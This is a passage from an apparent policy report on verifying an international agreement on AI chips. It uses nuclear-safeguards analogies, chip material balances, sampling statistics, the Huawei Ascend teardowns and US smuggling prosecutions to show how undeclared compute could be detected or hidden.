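To conclude that a country had no undeclared cluster, inspectors would first need to know how many AI chips it should have. Nobody has an exact figure even for the whole world. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that infers chip sales from companies' revenue and announcements and from press reports.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In April, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) described 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the stock grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that pace, it would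 have reached about 35 million by the middle of 2026, and more than 60% of it would have been less than a year old.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone made up about half of it by mid-2026, according to a Russian summary of Epoch's figures, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC assembles the majority of the most advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to owners in the United States and about 10% to owners in China, including Chinese-made chips.

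Stocks of bomb material change much more slowly than stocks of AI chips, by a few percent a year at most. The world has very roughly 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium. These totals are also outside estimates, since several nuclear-armed states publish no figures. An error of 0.5% in 500 tonnes of plutonium is 2.5 tonnes, or more than 300 significant quantities, so nobody could rule out a hidden bomb by trying to account for all the world's plutonium.

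The IAEA has never had to count all the world's bomb material. Most of it belongs to nuclear-armed states, which comprehensive safeguards do not cover. Inspectors draw up material balances in countries that usually own far less, as South Africa did. An agreement on AI chips would have to start with the largest owners.

### The chip balance

The equation for nuclear material needs only new names for its entries:

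unexplained chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − destruction − count

An invented country might report the following for one year:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 6,000,000 |
| Production | + 1,000,000 |
| Imports | + 3,500,000 |
| Exports | − 300,000 |
| Destruction | − 200,000 |
| Expected stock | 10,000,000 |
| Inspectors' count | 9,950,000 |
| Unexplained | 50,000 |

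The gap of 50,000 chips is only 0.5% of the expected stock, but that is enough chips for ten clusters of 5,000. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a government that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of that size.

A gap of about 50,000 chips has also appeared in practice. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors in under three years, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. These figures do not show whether the rest were in storage, in transit or held by someone else. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted them.

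Each entry in the balance has its own weakness. Factories make chips on silicon wafers. Each wafer has room for several dozen large chips, and some of them do not work. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers with 60 chips each and declares that 65% of the chips work, when the true figure is 70%. It then has 300,000 working chips that appear in no record. Inspectors could prevent this by counting the finished chips and watching the factory destroy the rejects.

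Imports and exports of AI chips are difficult to count from public records. Understanding AI points out that US trade statistics have no category for AI chips, and that most are imported under the category for large computers. Two countries may also record the same trade differently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but trade statistics also differ for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third country.

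A US rule of 16 November 2026 may lead to better records. It requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments every month. Inspectors could use these reports for the import entry. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls the rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

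A country can easily exaggerate how many chips it has destroyed. If the invented country had reported 250,000 destroyed chips instead of 200,000, the gap would have disappeared, and 50,000 working chips could still be in a warehouse. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the chips being destroyed, or at least examine the remains.

### Why outside estimates are not enough

Estimates from revenue are much too rough to reveal a gap of 0.5%. Epoch AI starts from figures such as the $102.3 billion that Nvidia earned from computing products in its 2025 fiscal year, divides them among the types of chip and uses prices to estimate how many Nvidia sold. With hypothetical average prices of $25,000 and $30,000, the estimates for that year would be about 4.1 million and 3.4 million chips, so a $5,000 error in the price would change the estimate by almost 700,000 chips. Nvidia's revenue has since grown,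 and Constellation Research's *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge* gives the company's total for a single quarter of 2026 as $96.2 billion.

For most of Epoch AI's estimates, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the lower end. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, partly because Nvidia has disclosed how many chips it has shipped from its Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and its Blackwell generation. It is least confident in its Amazon figures. Its data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. It does not subtract retired chips, but it expects this to make little difference because most of the stock is new.

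An estimate for one country is even less certain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips bought legally, smuggled into China, or made by Chinese companies, and the chips in other countries that Chinese users could reach over the internet. The total was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague's separate estimate, based on the computing power that China's AI models seemed to need, was nearly the same. Despite this encouraging agreement, ChinaTalk claims confidence only in the order of magnitude, mainly because smuggling and remote use are so hard to see from outside.

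Remote use also complicates the idea of a national stock. In April ChinaTalk estimated that it made up more than a third of China's computing power, but by November had revised that to about a fifth. A chip in a Malaysian data centre belongs in Malaysia's balance even if a Chinese company uses it. If an agreement covered China but not Malaysia, inspectors could account for every chip in China and still miss a large part of the computing power Chinese developers were using.

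Inspectors would have an advantage over these analysts because the companies' own records include chip counts as well as revenue. They should also balance the number of chips of each model before converting to computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which Epoch AI equates to 2 million H100s. If 2,000 of those TPUs were missing, the loss would equal 5,000 H100s.

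The conversion also depends on the workload. Epoch's newer index measures how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents. By that measure, one Nvidia GB300 chip equals eight H200s, although its advantage in peak speed is much smaller. An agreement that counted only H100-equivalents would therefore need to specify which measure of equivalence to use.

### Exact counts, false openings

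Inspectors can count chips exactly. Plutonium in solution can only be measured, and because instruments always leave some error, inspectors at a reprocessing plant have to disregard small shortfalls. A count of 5,000 chips has no measurement error, so if inspectors find 4,990, either ten chips are missing or somebody has made a mistake in the books or the count.

If the register lists every chip separately, auditors can identify which chips are missing and trace each one to its last known owner. They can't do this for individual grams of plutonium missing from a tank. Auditors would therefore investigate a 0.5% gap in a chip register, while the same gap at a large nuclear plant might be normal measurement error.

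The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent than nuclear material. Baker describes how, under some of them, each side declared the number, types and locations of all the missiles and other weapons the treaty covered. The other side checked these declarations with satellites and on-site inspections that involved mostly simple measurements. The strongest of these systems have had no known major failure. But AI chips are much smaller and more numerous than missiles. One chip fits in a suitcase, and a single state may own millions.

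The most serious difficulty is the opening stock. Suppose the invented country had 6,050,000 chips when the count began but declared 6,000,000 and put the other 50,000 in crates. If it reports everything else honestly, the balance will be exactly zero in the first year and every year after. The inspectors could count all the declared chips perfectly and never find the crates.

A false opening inventory is riskier for a state when it covers nuclear material than when it covers chips. Inspectors could check South Africa's declaration against the electricity and uranium feed its enrichment plant had used and the depleted uranium it had produced, and the age of a few particles contradicted North Korea's declaration. Making chips leaves no comparable evidence in the country that buys them. Chips in a crate shed no identifiable dust and use no power, and removing a thousand of them from a room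 leaves no sign that they were there.

Sellers' records are the best substitute. Unlike South Africa's paper archive, a foreign supplier's records are outside the control of the state under inspection. If Nvidia's records show 6,050,000 chips delivered to the country and the declaration lists 6,000,000, the state has to explain the difference. But those records may name only the first buyer, not later ones. An honest state may have lost track of chips that its companies resold abroad before anyone asked them to keep records, so in the first years a shortfall would be weak evidence of cheating.

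Chips of the same model are interchangeable. A country that had secretly imported 50,000 chips could move 50,000 registered ones to a hidden site and replace them with the unregistered ones. Counting the chips would not reveal the swap, so inspectors also have to identify individual chips.

The opening figure matters less as the country's computing power grows. If that power multiplies by 2.6 each year, 50,000 hidden chips that were about 0.8% of it at the start are about 0.12% two years later, and inspectors will have watched most of the newer chips leave the factory. But the hidden chips still work, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. An old hidden stock could therefore be enough to train a dangerous model.

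### Checking the list by random sample

Inspectors do not need to look at all 10 million chips to test a declaration. They can draw entries at random from the list, go to the stated locations and check whether the chips are there. If a share f of the entries is false and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the entries on a long list of chips are false, and inspectors always recognise a false entry when they check it, each check has a 99% chance of missing the problem. The chance that 299 checks in a row all miss it is only 5%, so about 300 checks are enough for 95% confidence of finding at least one false entry. The length of the list makes little difference. A list of only 5,000 chips with 50 false entries would still require about 290 checks.

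The size of the deception matters much more. For a list of 10 million chips:

| False entries | Share of the list | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 598 |
| 5,000 | 0.05% | 5,990 |

The effort is modest. Inspectors would need to check fewer than one chip in 1,600 to detect even a deception that supplied a single cluster of 5,000 chips. If they recognise only half of the false entries they check, perhaps because a broken chip looks like a working one, they would need about twice as many checks.

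Travel is a bigger burden. If the chips are spread evenly over 1,000 data centres, 300 randomly chosen entries will be in about 260 of them. Inspectors might prefer to visit 30 data centres and check ten chips in each, but this is much less likely to detect false entries concentrated in a few places. If all the false entries are in ten of the 1,000 data centres, 30 visits have only about a 26% chance of reaching any of those ten, however many chips the inspectors check on each visit. Baker nevertheless estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that inspecting chips in data centres would cost about the same as nuclear nonproliferation inspections or less.

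Sampling the declared list can reveal that a state has moved registered chips to a secret site, because some entries will then lead to empty racks. But a sample will never include the 50,000 chips that the invented country left out of its opening stock, because they are not on the list.

A successful sample also goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest installing security cameras at the data centres, which inspectors could do immediately if the state let them in. New chips could instead report their location by replying to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 km from the server. To prove its identity, the chip signs the answer with a secret key stored inside it. If somebody extracts the key, another device could answer for the chip from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart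 estimate that developing chips with stronger security and replacing most of the existing stock with them would take two to five years.

### Factories, data centres or both

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. They point out that fewer than 20 factories make the world's AI chips, while there were about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts by 2023. More than 80% of data centres' electricity goes to non-AI work, so most of the buildings inspectors searched would contain no AI chips. Some data centres also house secret government networks, so a state may refuse to open them for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

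Their main argument concerns distributed training, in which several distant clusters train one model together. If this works at large scale, a state could replace one cluster of 100,000 chips with 20 clusters of 5,000. Even if the arrangement cost 30% more, a government determined to break the agreement could afford it. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Chips' energy efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so after three years a cluster with the same computing power would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

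This argument is strong for a single cluster but weaker for all 20. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of finding each cluster. If the chances are independent, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one, which would be enough to expose the violation. A careful state would hide all 20 in the same way, so the chances would not be independent and the true figure would be lower. Still, a state that splits up its training run gives inspectors more sites to find.

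Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips from the factory and searching for the buildings that house them. Tracking works best for chips made after it begins, while chips that were already in private hands may be discovered only when somebody finds the building where they are running. Each method may also expose a cluster that the other misses. If the register has a 70% chance of exposing a hidden cluster and the search for buildings has a 40% chance, together they have an 82% chance, provided that the same deception would not defeat both.

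The search is likely to be weakest where governments would most want it to succeed. Epoch's data include only the Chinese clusters that researchers have been able to verify, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Finding no cluster in such a catalogue is therefore hardly evidence that none exists.

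Tracking chips from the factory works only if inspectors know about every factory. Chips from a secret plant would not appear in the production figures or any seller's records, so the totals would still match without them. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start tracking the chip supply chain well before they have an agreement to verify.

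## Huawei's Ascend processors: tracing a chip's origin by taking it apart

A factory's records show who ordered a chip but not who ends up with it. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese technology company Huawei in September 2020 because of US export controls. Four years later, analysts took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a TSMC chip inside.

The analysts worked for TechInsights, a Canadian firm that sells technical studies of electronics. They had taken apart an Ascend 910B, then widely seen as the most advanced AI chip from a Chinese company. TechInsights released its analysis on 9 October 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Two weeks later, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported, citing unnamed people, that the firm had taken apart "at least one" of the processors.

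The finding was a surprise because observers had assumed that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, made the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, which compared photographs of the 910B and the older Ascend 910, also named SMIC. The photographs showed that the 910B had fewer processing cores, which was good evidence that Huawei had changed the design but weak evidence about which factory had made the chip.

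### From the package to the transistors

TechInsights sells its full reports to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check all its measurements of the 910B. But laboratories generally examine chips in the same order, starting with the package. An AI processor usually contains several pieces of silicon, called dies, mounted side by side. The original Ascend 910 held one die for AI calculations, one for input and output, four stacks of memory and two dummy dies. An X-ray shows this arrangement before the package is opened. Analysts then remove the lid and dissolve or grind away the surrounding material, which usually destroys the processor.

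Analysts use an optical microscope to look for markings in the metal of each die, where designers often put a company name, part number or year. These markings can identify the designer and the approximate date of the design, but a designer who wants to hide can leave them out.

The size and layout of a die are harder to disguise. Analysts measure its length and width, then strip off the metal layers to photograph the cores and memory blocks underneath. A factory prints this pattern with a set of masks, which work like stencils and cost millions of dollars for an advanced chip. Two dies that match in size and layout almost certainly share a design.

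To identify the factory, analysts cut through a die and examine the edge with an electron microscope. The transistors are at the bottom, under a dozen or more layers of metal wiring. Manufacturers build these structures in different shapes, sizes and materials. The most useful measurement is often the pitch, the distance from one repeated structure, such as a wire or transistor gate, to the next. The process name is less helpful because "7 nanometre" is a commercial label, and nothing on the chip has to measure 7 nanometres (nm).

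Repetition makes the pitch easy to measure accurately. Suppose one factory's wires are 40 nm apart and another's are 42 nm apart. Over 20 spacings, the totals are 800 nm and 840 nm. Even if the microscope's scale is wrong by 1%, or about 8 nm, an analyst can tell the two apart.

Measuring a single dimension of a chip can still mislead. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that opened a teardown laboratory in 2026, first examined Huawei's Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes with its N+3 process. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that the finest wires had a pitch of 32.5 nm. That is tighter than on Intel's much newer 18A process, but SMIC's transistor density was 38% lower. An analyst who had measured only the wires would have overestimated SMIC's progress by a generation or more.

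Analysts compare a chip's dimensions and materials with those of chips whose origin they already know. This can distinguish even closely related manufacturing processes. According to heise online's *Surprise*, SMIC had copied TSMC's earlier 7 nm technology, yet TechInsights could clearly attribute the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor, to SMIC and the Ascend 910B to TSMC.

Dating is the weakest part of the examination. A die can't be older than the process used to make it, but that gives only an earliest possible date. A year in the die's markings usually refers to the design, and a date code on the package usually refers to the assembly. Two dies made from the same masks a year apart may look identical. The swipes from North Korea showed that plutonium can be dated from when it was purified, but a die contains nothing that allows comparable dating.

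This mattered for the 910B, for which heise online listed three possible explanations. Huawei might have stored the dies since 2020, TSMC might still have been supplying it directly or through other companies, or SMIC might have learned to copy TSMC more exactly than anyone expected. The geometry of the transistors is good evidence against a copy, but investigators needed TSMC's order books to decide between old stock and new deliveries.

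### The trail to Sophgo

TechInsights told TSMC about the die before publishing its report, according to The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024). TSMC makes chips that other companies design and needs a die's complete layout to produce it, so it could search its orders for the same design. It matched the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped shipping to the company. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024) reports that Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

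TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, which could be true even if Sophgo had passed the dies on to Huawei. Huawei made a broader denial, telling reporters that it had "not produced any chips via TSMC" since the US rule of 2020, according to Silicon UK's *US Orders TSMC To Halt AI Chip Sales To China*. That is hard to reconcile with Sophgo's order unless Huawei meant only chips it had ordered in its own name.

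*Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, in Tom's Hardware, also reported that TSMC had indicated it had already caught Huawei trying to order the 910B through a proxy and refused the order. If so, the match with Sophgo's order suggests that TSMC caught the attempt late or caught only one of several.

In November 2024, before the die's route to the 910B was fully public, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were suitable for AI and made with 7 nm or more advanced processes. Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, said the order would also give officials time to find out whether other companies were diverting chips to Huawei. Reuters could not establish the die's route at the time. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei.

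Later accounts are more definite. In a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called Sophgo a front company through which Huawei obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024. If those dates are right, old stock cannot be the main explanation, but the dates come from records and intelligence that the public has not seen.

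TSMC may still be fined for its role. In April 2025, two people familiar with the US investigation expected a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a penalty of that size implies sales of at least $500 million. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC confirms that it notified the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 and has cooperated since. The report lists only one material legal proceeding, a patent dispute.

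People disagree about whether TSMC should have noticed earlier. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that the design was plainly meant for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company based in China. TSMC replies in effect that a manufacturer knows little about what happens to a chip after delivery, and that it may be unable to verify the performance figures that export controls depend on. The second argument is weaker, because although TSMC could not know who would buy a die from Sophgo, it had the layout on which Heim based his conclusion.

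American rules now put more of this burden on the factory. A rule from early 2025 required manufacturers to presume that advanced chips were restricted AI processors unless an exemption applied, but that May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule on chip shipments to Malaysia and other countries contains a similar presumption for logic chips made with 16/14 nm or finer processes that meet certain transistor counts, unless an approved designer attests that a chip is not restricted. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a report, which TSMC has not confirmed, that the company paused several shipments while it checked the customers. If the checks work, front companies will find it harder to place orders, and fewer cases will depend on taking apart the finished product.

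### The 910C and the chips nobody opened

In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, and finished its first analyses. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the firm again found TSMC dies, as well as memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, in multiple samples.

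The full Bloomberg article, which a forum user reposted under the title *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, explains that Huawei makes a 910C by packaging two 910B dies together. TSMC said the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making them. TSMC has an obvious interest in saying this, and a matching design alone cannot show when a die was made. But Huawei had a large stock to draw on, so TSMC's account is plausible.

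The memory was an older type of high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. One sample contained Samsung's version and another SK Hynix's. Both companies had introduced the product years before the United States restricted sales of such memory to China in late 2024. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei in 2020, and Samsung said it had no business with restricted companies. Like the uranium particles in Iran, the memory proves that foreign material arrived, but not when it came or who brought it.

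A teardown also cannot show how many more processors there are. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said Huawei had more than 2 million TSMC dies. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) attributes the figure to the think tank's sources. Heim estimated nearly 3 million, and SemiAnalysis 2.9 million. If every die works and goes into a 910C, 2 million dies are enough for 1 million processors, and 2.9 million are enough for 1.45 million. The difference of 450,000 processors would fill 90 clusters of 5,000.

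A small sample also reveals little about the rest of production. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* says Huawei produces the 910C at SMIC, which could be true of some processors even though TechInsights found TSMC dies in others. Suppose analysts open three processors chosen at random and find TSMC dies in all of them. If a share s of all processors contained TSMC dies, the chance of this result would be s³, which is 5% when s is about 37%. The analysts could therefore say with 95% confidence only that at least about 37% of the processors contain TSMC dies. Even that claim would be too strong in practice, because laboratories open whatever processors they manage to buy, not a random sample.

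Teardowns could help more with secret chip factories, which sellers' records would miss. A die whose geometry matches no declared factory is strong evidence that an undeclared one exists. If such a factory made 2% of the chips on the open market, inspectors could buy 150 at random, without the state's permission, and have about a 95% chance of getting at least one from that factory. But a government that hid a factory would probably send its chips straight to a hidden data centre, so inspectors would have none to take apart.

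### Isotopes, trace elements and added tags

A teardown, like isotopic attribution, reveals a production history that the owner cannot easily rewrite. Huawei could not move the transistors in a finished die, even if it printed a new name on the package. The evidence lasts as long as the die does, even if no one ever switches it on. It can also identify a single customer's order, which a uranium particle rarely does.

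Unlike plutonium dust, a die does not spread, so analysts must have the chip itself. Inspectors inside a data centre would also have to persuade the owner to let them destroy it. If one entry in 200 were false, they would have to take apart 598 chips to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. At a hypothetical $25,000 per chip, that would cost about $15 million in hardware. Inspectors would do better to check most chips by their serial numbers and open only the suspicious ones. Opening a chip would still not show what it had computed, because its transistors have the same layout after a forbidden training run as before.

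Chemical analysis might add to the evidence from a chip's geometry. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) lists energy-dispersive spectroscopy among the common ways to detect counterfeit chips, alongside X-rays and electron microscopes. The technique uses an electron beam to make each element in the sample emit X-rays of characteristic energies, so analysts can tell, for example, whether a wire is copper or cobalt. This helps distinguish manufacturing processes, but the technique does not measure isotopes and usually misses elements at concentrations below about 0.1%.

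Secondary ion mass spectrometry, which nuclear laboratories use on uranium particles, can measure both isotopes and trace elements in a chip. It is hard to find a difference worth measuring, because manufacturers purify silicon until almost nothing of its geological origin remains, and many factories buy wafers from the same few suppliers. Some manufacturing steps alter the isotopes. To change how silicon conducts, factories shoot charged atoms into it with a machine that sorts them by mass, much as Iraq's calutrons did. Boron added this way is almost entirely boron-11, compared with 80% in nature. But factories all over the world use such machines, for car and phone chips as well as AI chips, so the altered boron does not reveal which factory made a chip.

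Tracing a chip to its factory by chemical analysis is far less established than teardowns or the isotopic analysis of nuclear material. To rely on it, inspectors would need evidence that chips from one factory are consistently chemically more similar to each other than to chips from other factories, even after the factory changes suppliers.

A manufacturer could instead add a tag to its chips. In 2012 the US Defense Logistics Agency began requiring suppliers to mark certain microchips with plant DNA, so that a laboratory could later confirm where they came from. This shows tagging is practical for catching counterfeits, where honest suppliers want buyers to recognise their products. Under an agreement on AI chips, a tag would confirm the origin of a declared chip, but a secret factory would not add one. The chips already in use, equivalent to tens of millions of H100s, also have no tags.

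## Smuggling cases: serial numbers and paper trails

AI chips carry serial numbers, and the companies that sell and ship them keep invoices, delivery notes and payment records. These records were tested when traders began moving Nvidia chips to China without the licence that US law requires. Ansari points out that export controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and to notice when it passes through a third country, but the controls provide neither ability. Criminal investigators had to reconstruct the chips' routes afterwards.

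### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 US authorities announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that sent Nvidia chips to China. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers, and Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers from China. The government seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

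The other charges, against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT firm, were still allegations when the department announced them. Prosecutors say that intermediaries bought chips for Gong's group by claiming the chips were for customers who needed no export licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. After officials detained a shipment, Yuan allegedly discussed what to tell them.

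### The servers in the warehouse

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York brought a larger case against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A shipping firm allegedly repacked them for China.

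The $2.5 billion covers everything the company bought from the manufacturer in that period. Prosecutors valued only part of what went to China, at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

Inspectors visited the company's warehouses at least twice. The manufacturer's compliance staff audited them in August 2025 and, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the staff were looking at non-working replicas. In December 2025 the defendants' side allegedly prepared falsely labelled replicas again for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

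Sun pleaded guilty in the autumn of 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. No court has yet tested the charges against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, or Chang, who remains at large. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says the company is not a defendant. In August the company said an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

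### Malaysia and Singapore

On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. They accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Exports to those two countries needed no licence at the time. Lui has not been convicted.

The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the evidence for one order. A purchase order listed 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly wrote to a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. Prosecutors also say Lui's company received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia.

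Each document about the 27 servers could be accurate and still mislead anyone who read it alone. The packing list gave the correct first destination, but the second appeared only in the later email.

### How long the shipments went unnoticed

| Case | Earliest date given for the scheme | First plea or charge | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | November 2023 | October 2025 | 23 months |
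| Supermicro-linked | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Lui | 2023 | September 2026 | at least 33 months |

The Gatekeeper date comes from court documents cited in The Standard's *US Justice Department accuses two Chinese men*. All three intervals overstate how long the shipments went unnoticed, because investigators need time to build a case before charging anyone. In Gatekeeper, officials had already detained some of the goods. In the Supermicro-linked case, the Commerce Department inspected the warehouse three months before the charges, although by then the alleged scheme was more than two years old.

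Even a shorter delay would matter under an agreement on AI. If 5,000 smuggled chips ran continuously for 23 months, they would supply about 84 million chip-hours. The 30-day training run on 10,000 chips described earlier needed 7.2 million.

The Justice Department announced the first two cases without explaining what had originally alerted investigators. It may have been an informant, a customs check, a suspicious payment or something else. The published evidence shows only what investigators could use once they were looking, mostly money, messages and video.

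Payments were especially useful evidence because a smuggler can fake a label for almost nothing but still has to pay the manufacturer, with money that comes from somebody in China. The transfers resemble the electricity records of South Africa's enrichment plant, which a forger would have had to make consistent with all the other evidence. But international inspectors could not normally search bank accounts and emails as American investigators did. A government that wanted chips for itself could also pay through its own banks and issue genuine customs papers.

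Sellers can stop some orders before anything leaves the warehouse. EconoTimes describes a case in Tampa where the supposed buyer of the chips was a property company that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a property deal. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* covers another case from March 2026, involving servers bound for Thailand. Nvidia said that its customer checks had worked and that the buyers had received no chips from it. This is the company's own account, and it does not rule out that such buyers found another seller.

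### A label is not part of the chip

The alleged deception in the warehouse was possible because labels can be moved, unlike the transistors in a die. An inspector who reads the serial number on a box learns where the label is, but the chip may be somewhere else.

The sampling formula for chip registers assumed that inspectors would recognise a false entry when they saw one. Let r be the chance that they do. The chance of finding at least one false entry in n checks is then

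P = 1 − (1 − f·r)^n

where f is again the share of false entries. If the replicas look perfect and inspectors only read labels, r is zero, and so is P, no matter how many servers they count. A complete count of all 2,107 would be worthless. But suppose a tenth of the servers were replicas and inspectors picked 20 at random, switched them on and ran a short calculation on each. They would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one that did not work. If half the servers were replicas, 20 such checks would almost certainly find one.

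A working server is better evidence than a label, but inspectors also need to know that it contains the registered chips. Manufacturers can store an identifier in the silicon for software to read, but another device could report the same identifier. A secret key stored in the chip is harder to copy. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has published or supplied. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier answer won't pass the check.

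The check is only as reliable as the protection of the key, which is stored information. Some researchers would instead derive the key from tiny physical irregularities in each chip.

### Who holds the records

No single company has a chip's whole history. The main records and their usual holders are:

| Record | What it links | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | A piece of silicon to its production batch and first sale | Chip designer |
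| Server serial number | A machine to the chips installed in it and to a customer | Server manufacturer |
| Delivery log | A shipment to an address and a date | Seller and freight company |
| Customs declaration | A shipment to its stated contents and destination | Customs authorities |
| Payment | An order to the account that paid for it | Seller and banks |
| Warranty claim | A serial number to whoever asks for a repair | Server manufacturer or chip designer |
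| Software log | A chip identifier to a network address and a time | Data centre operator, and sometimes the chip designer |

Suppose inspectors find an unfamiliar chip in a data centre. The chip designer can look up its identifier and name the server manufacturer that bought it. The manufacturer can identify the server and its first customer, and the freight company can supply the delivery address. If that customer resold the server without keeping a record, the records end there, but the inspectors know whom to question.

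A lack of warranty claims can also be a clue. Suppose 5% of a certain chip model need repair each year and a customer has owned 5,000 of them for two years. The manufacturer would expect about 500 claims. If it has received none, the customer may be repairing the chips itself, or the chips may be in a country from which nobody will risk returning them. This is only a reason to visit, but it comes from records that the customer cannot alter.

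All these records are more useful to an inspector if the state under inspection does not control the companies that hold them. Most leading AI chip designers are American, so their records would help American inspectors check China more than they would help Chinese inspectors check the United States. An agreement between the two countries would have to require companies to open these records to both sides or to an international body.

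### How many chips were smuggled

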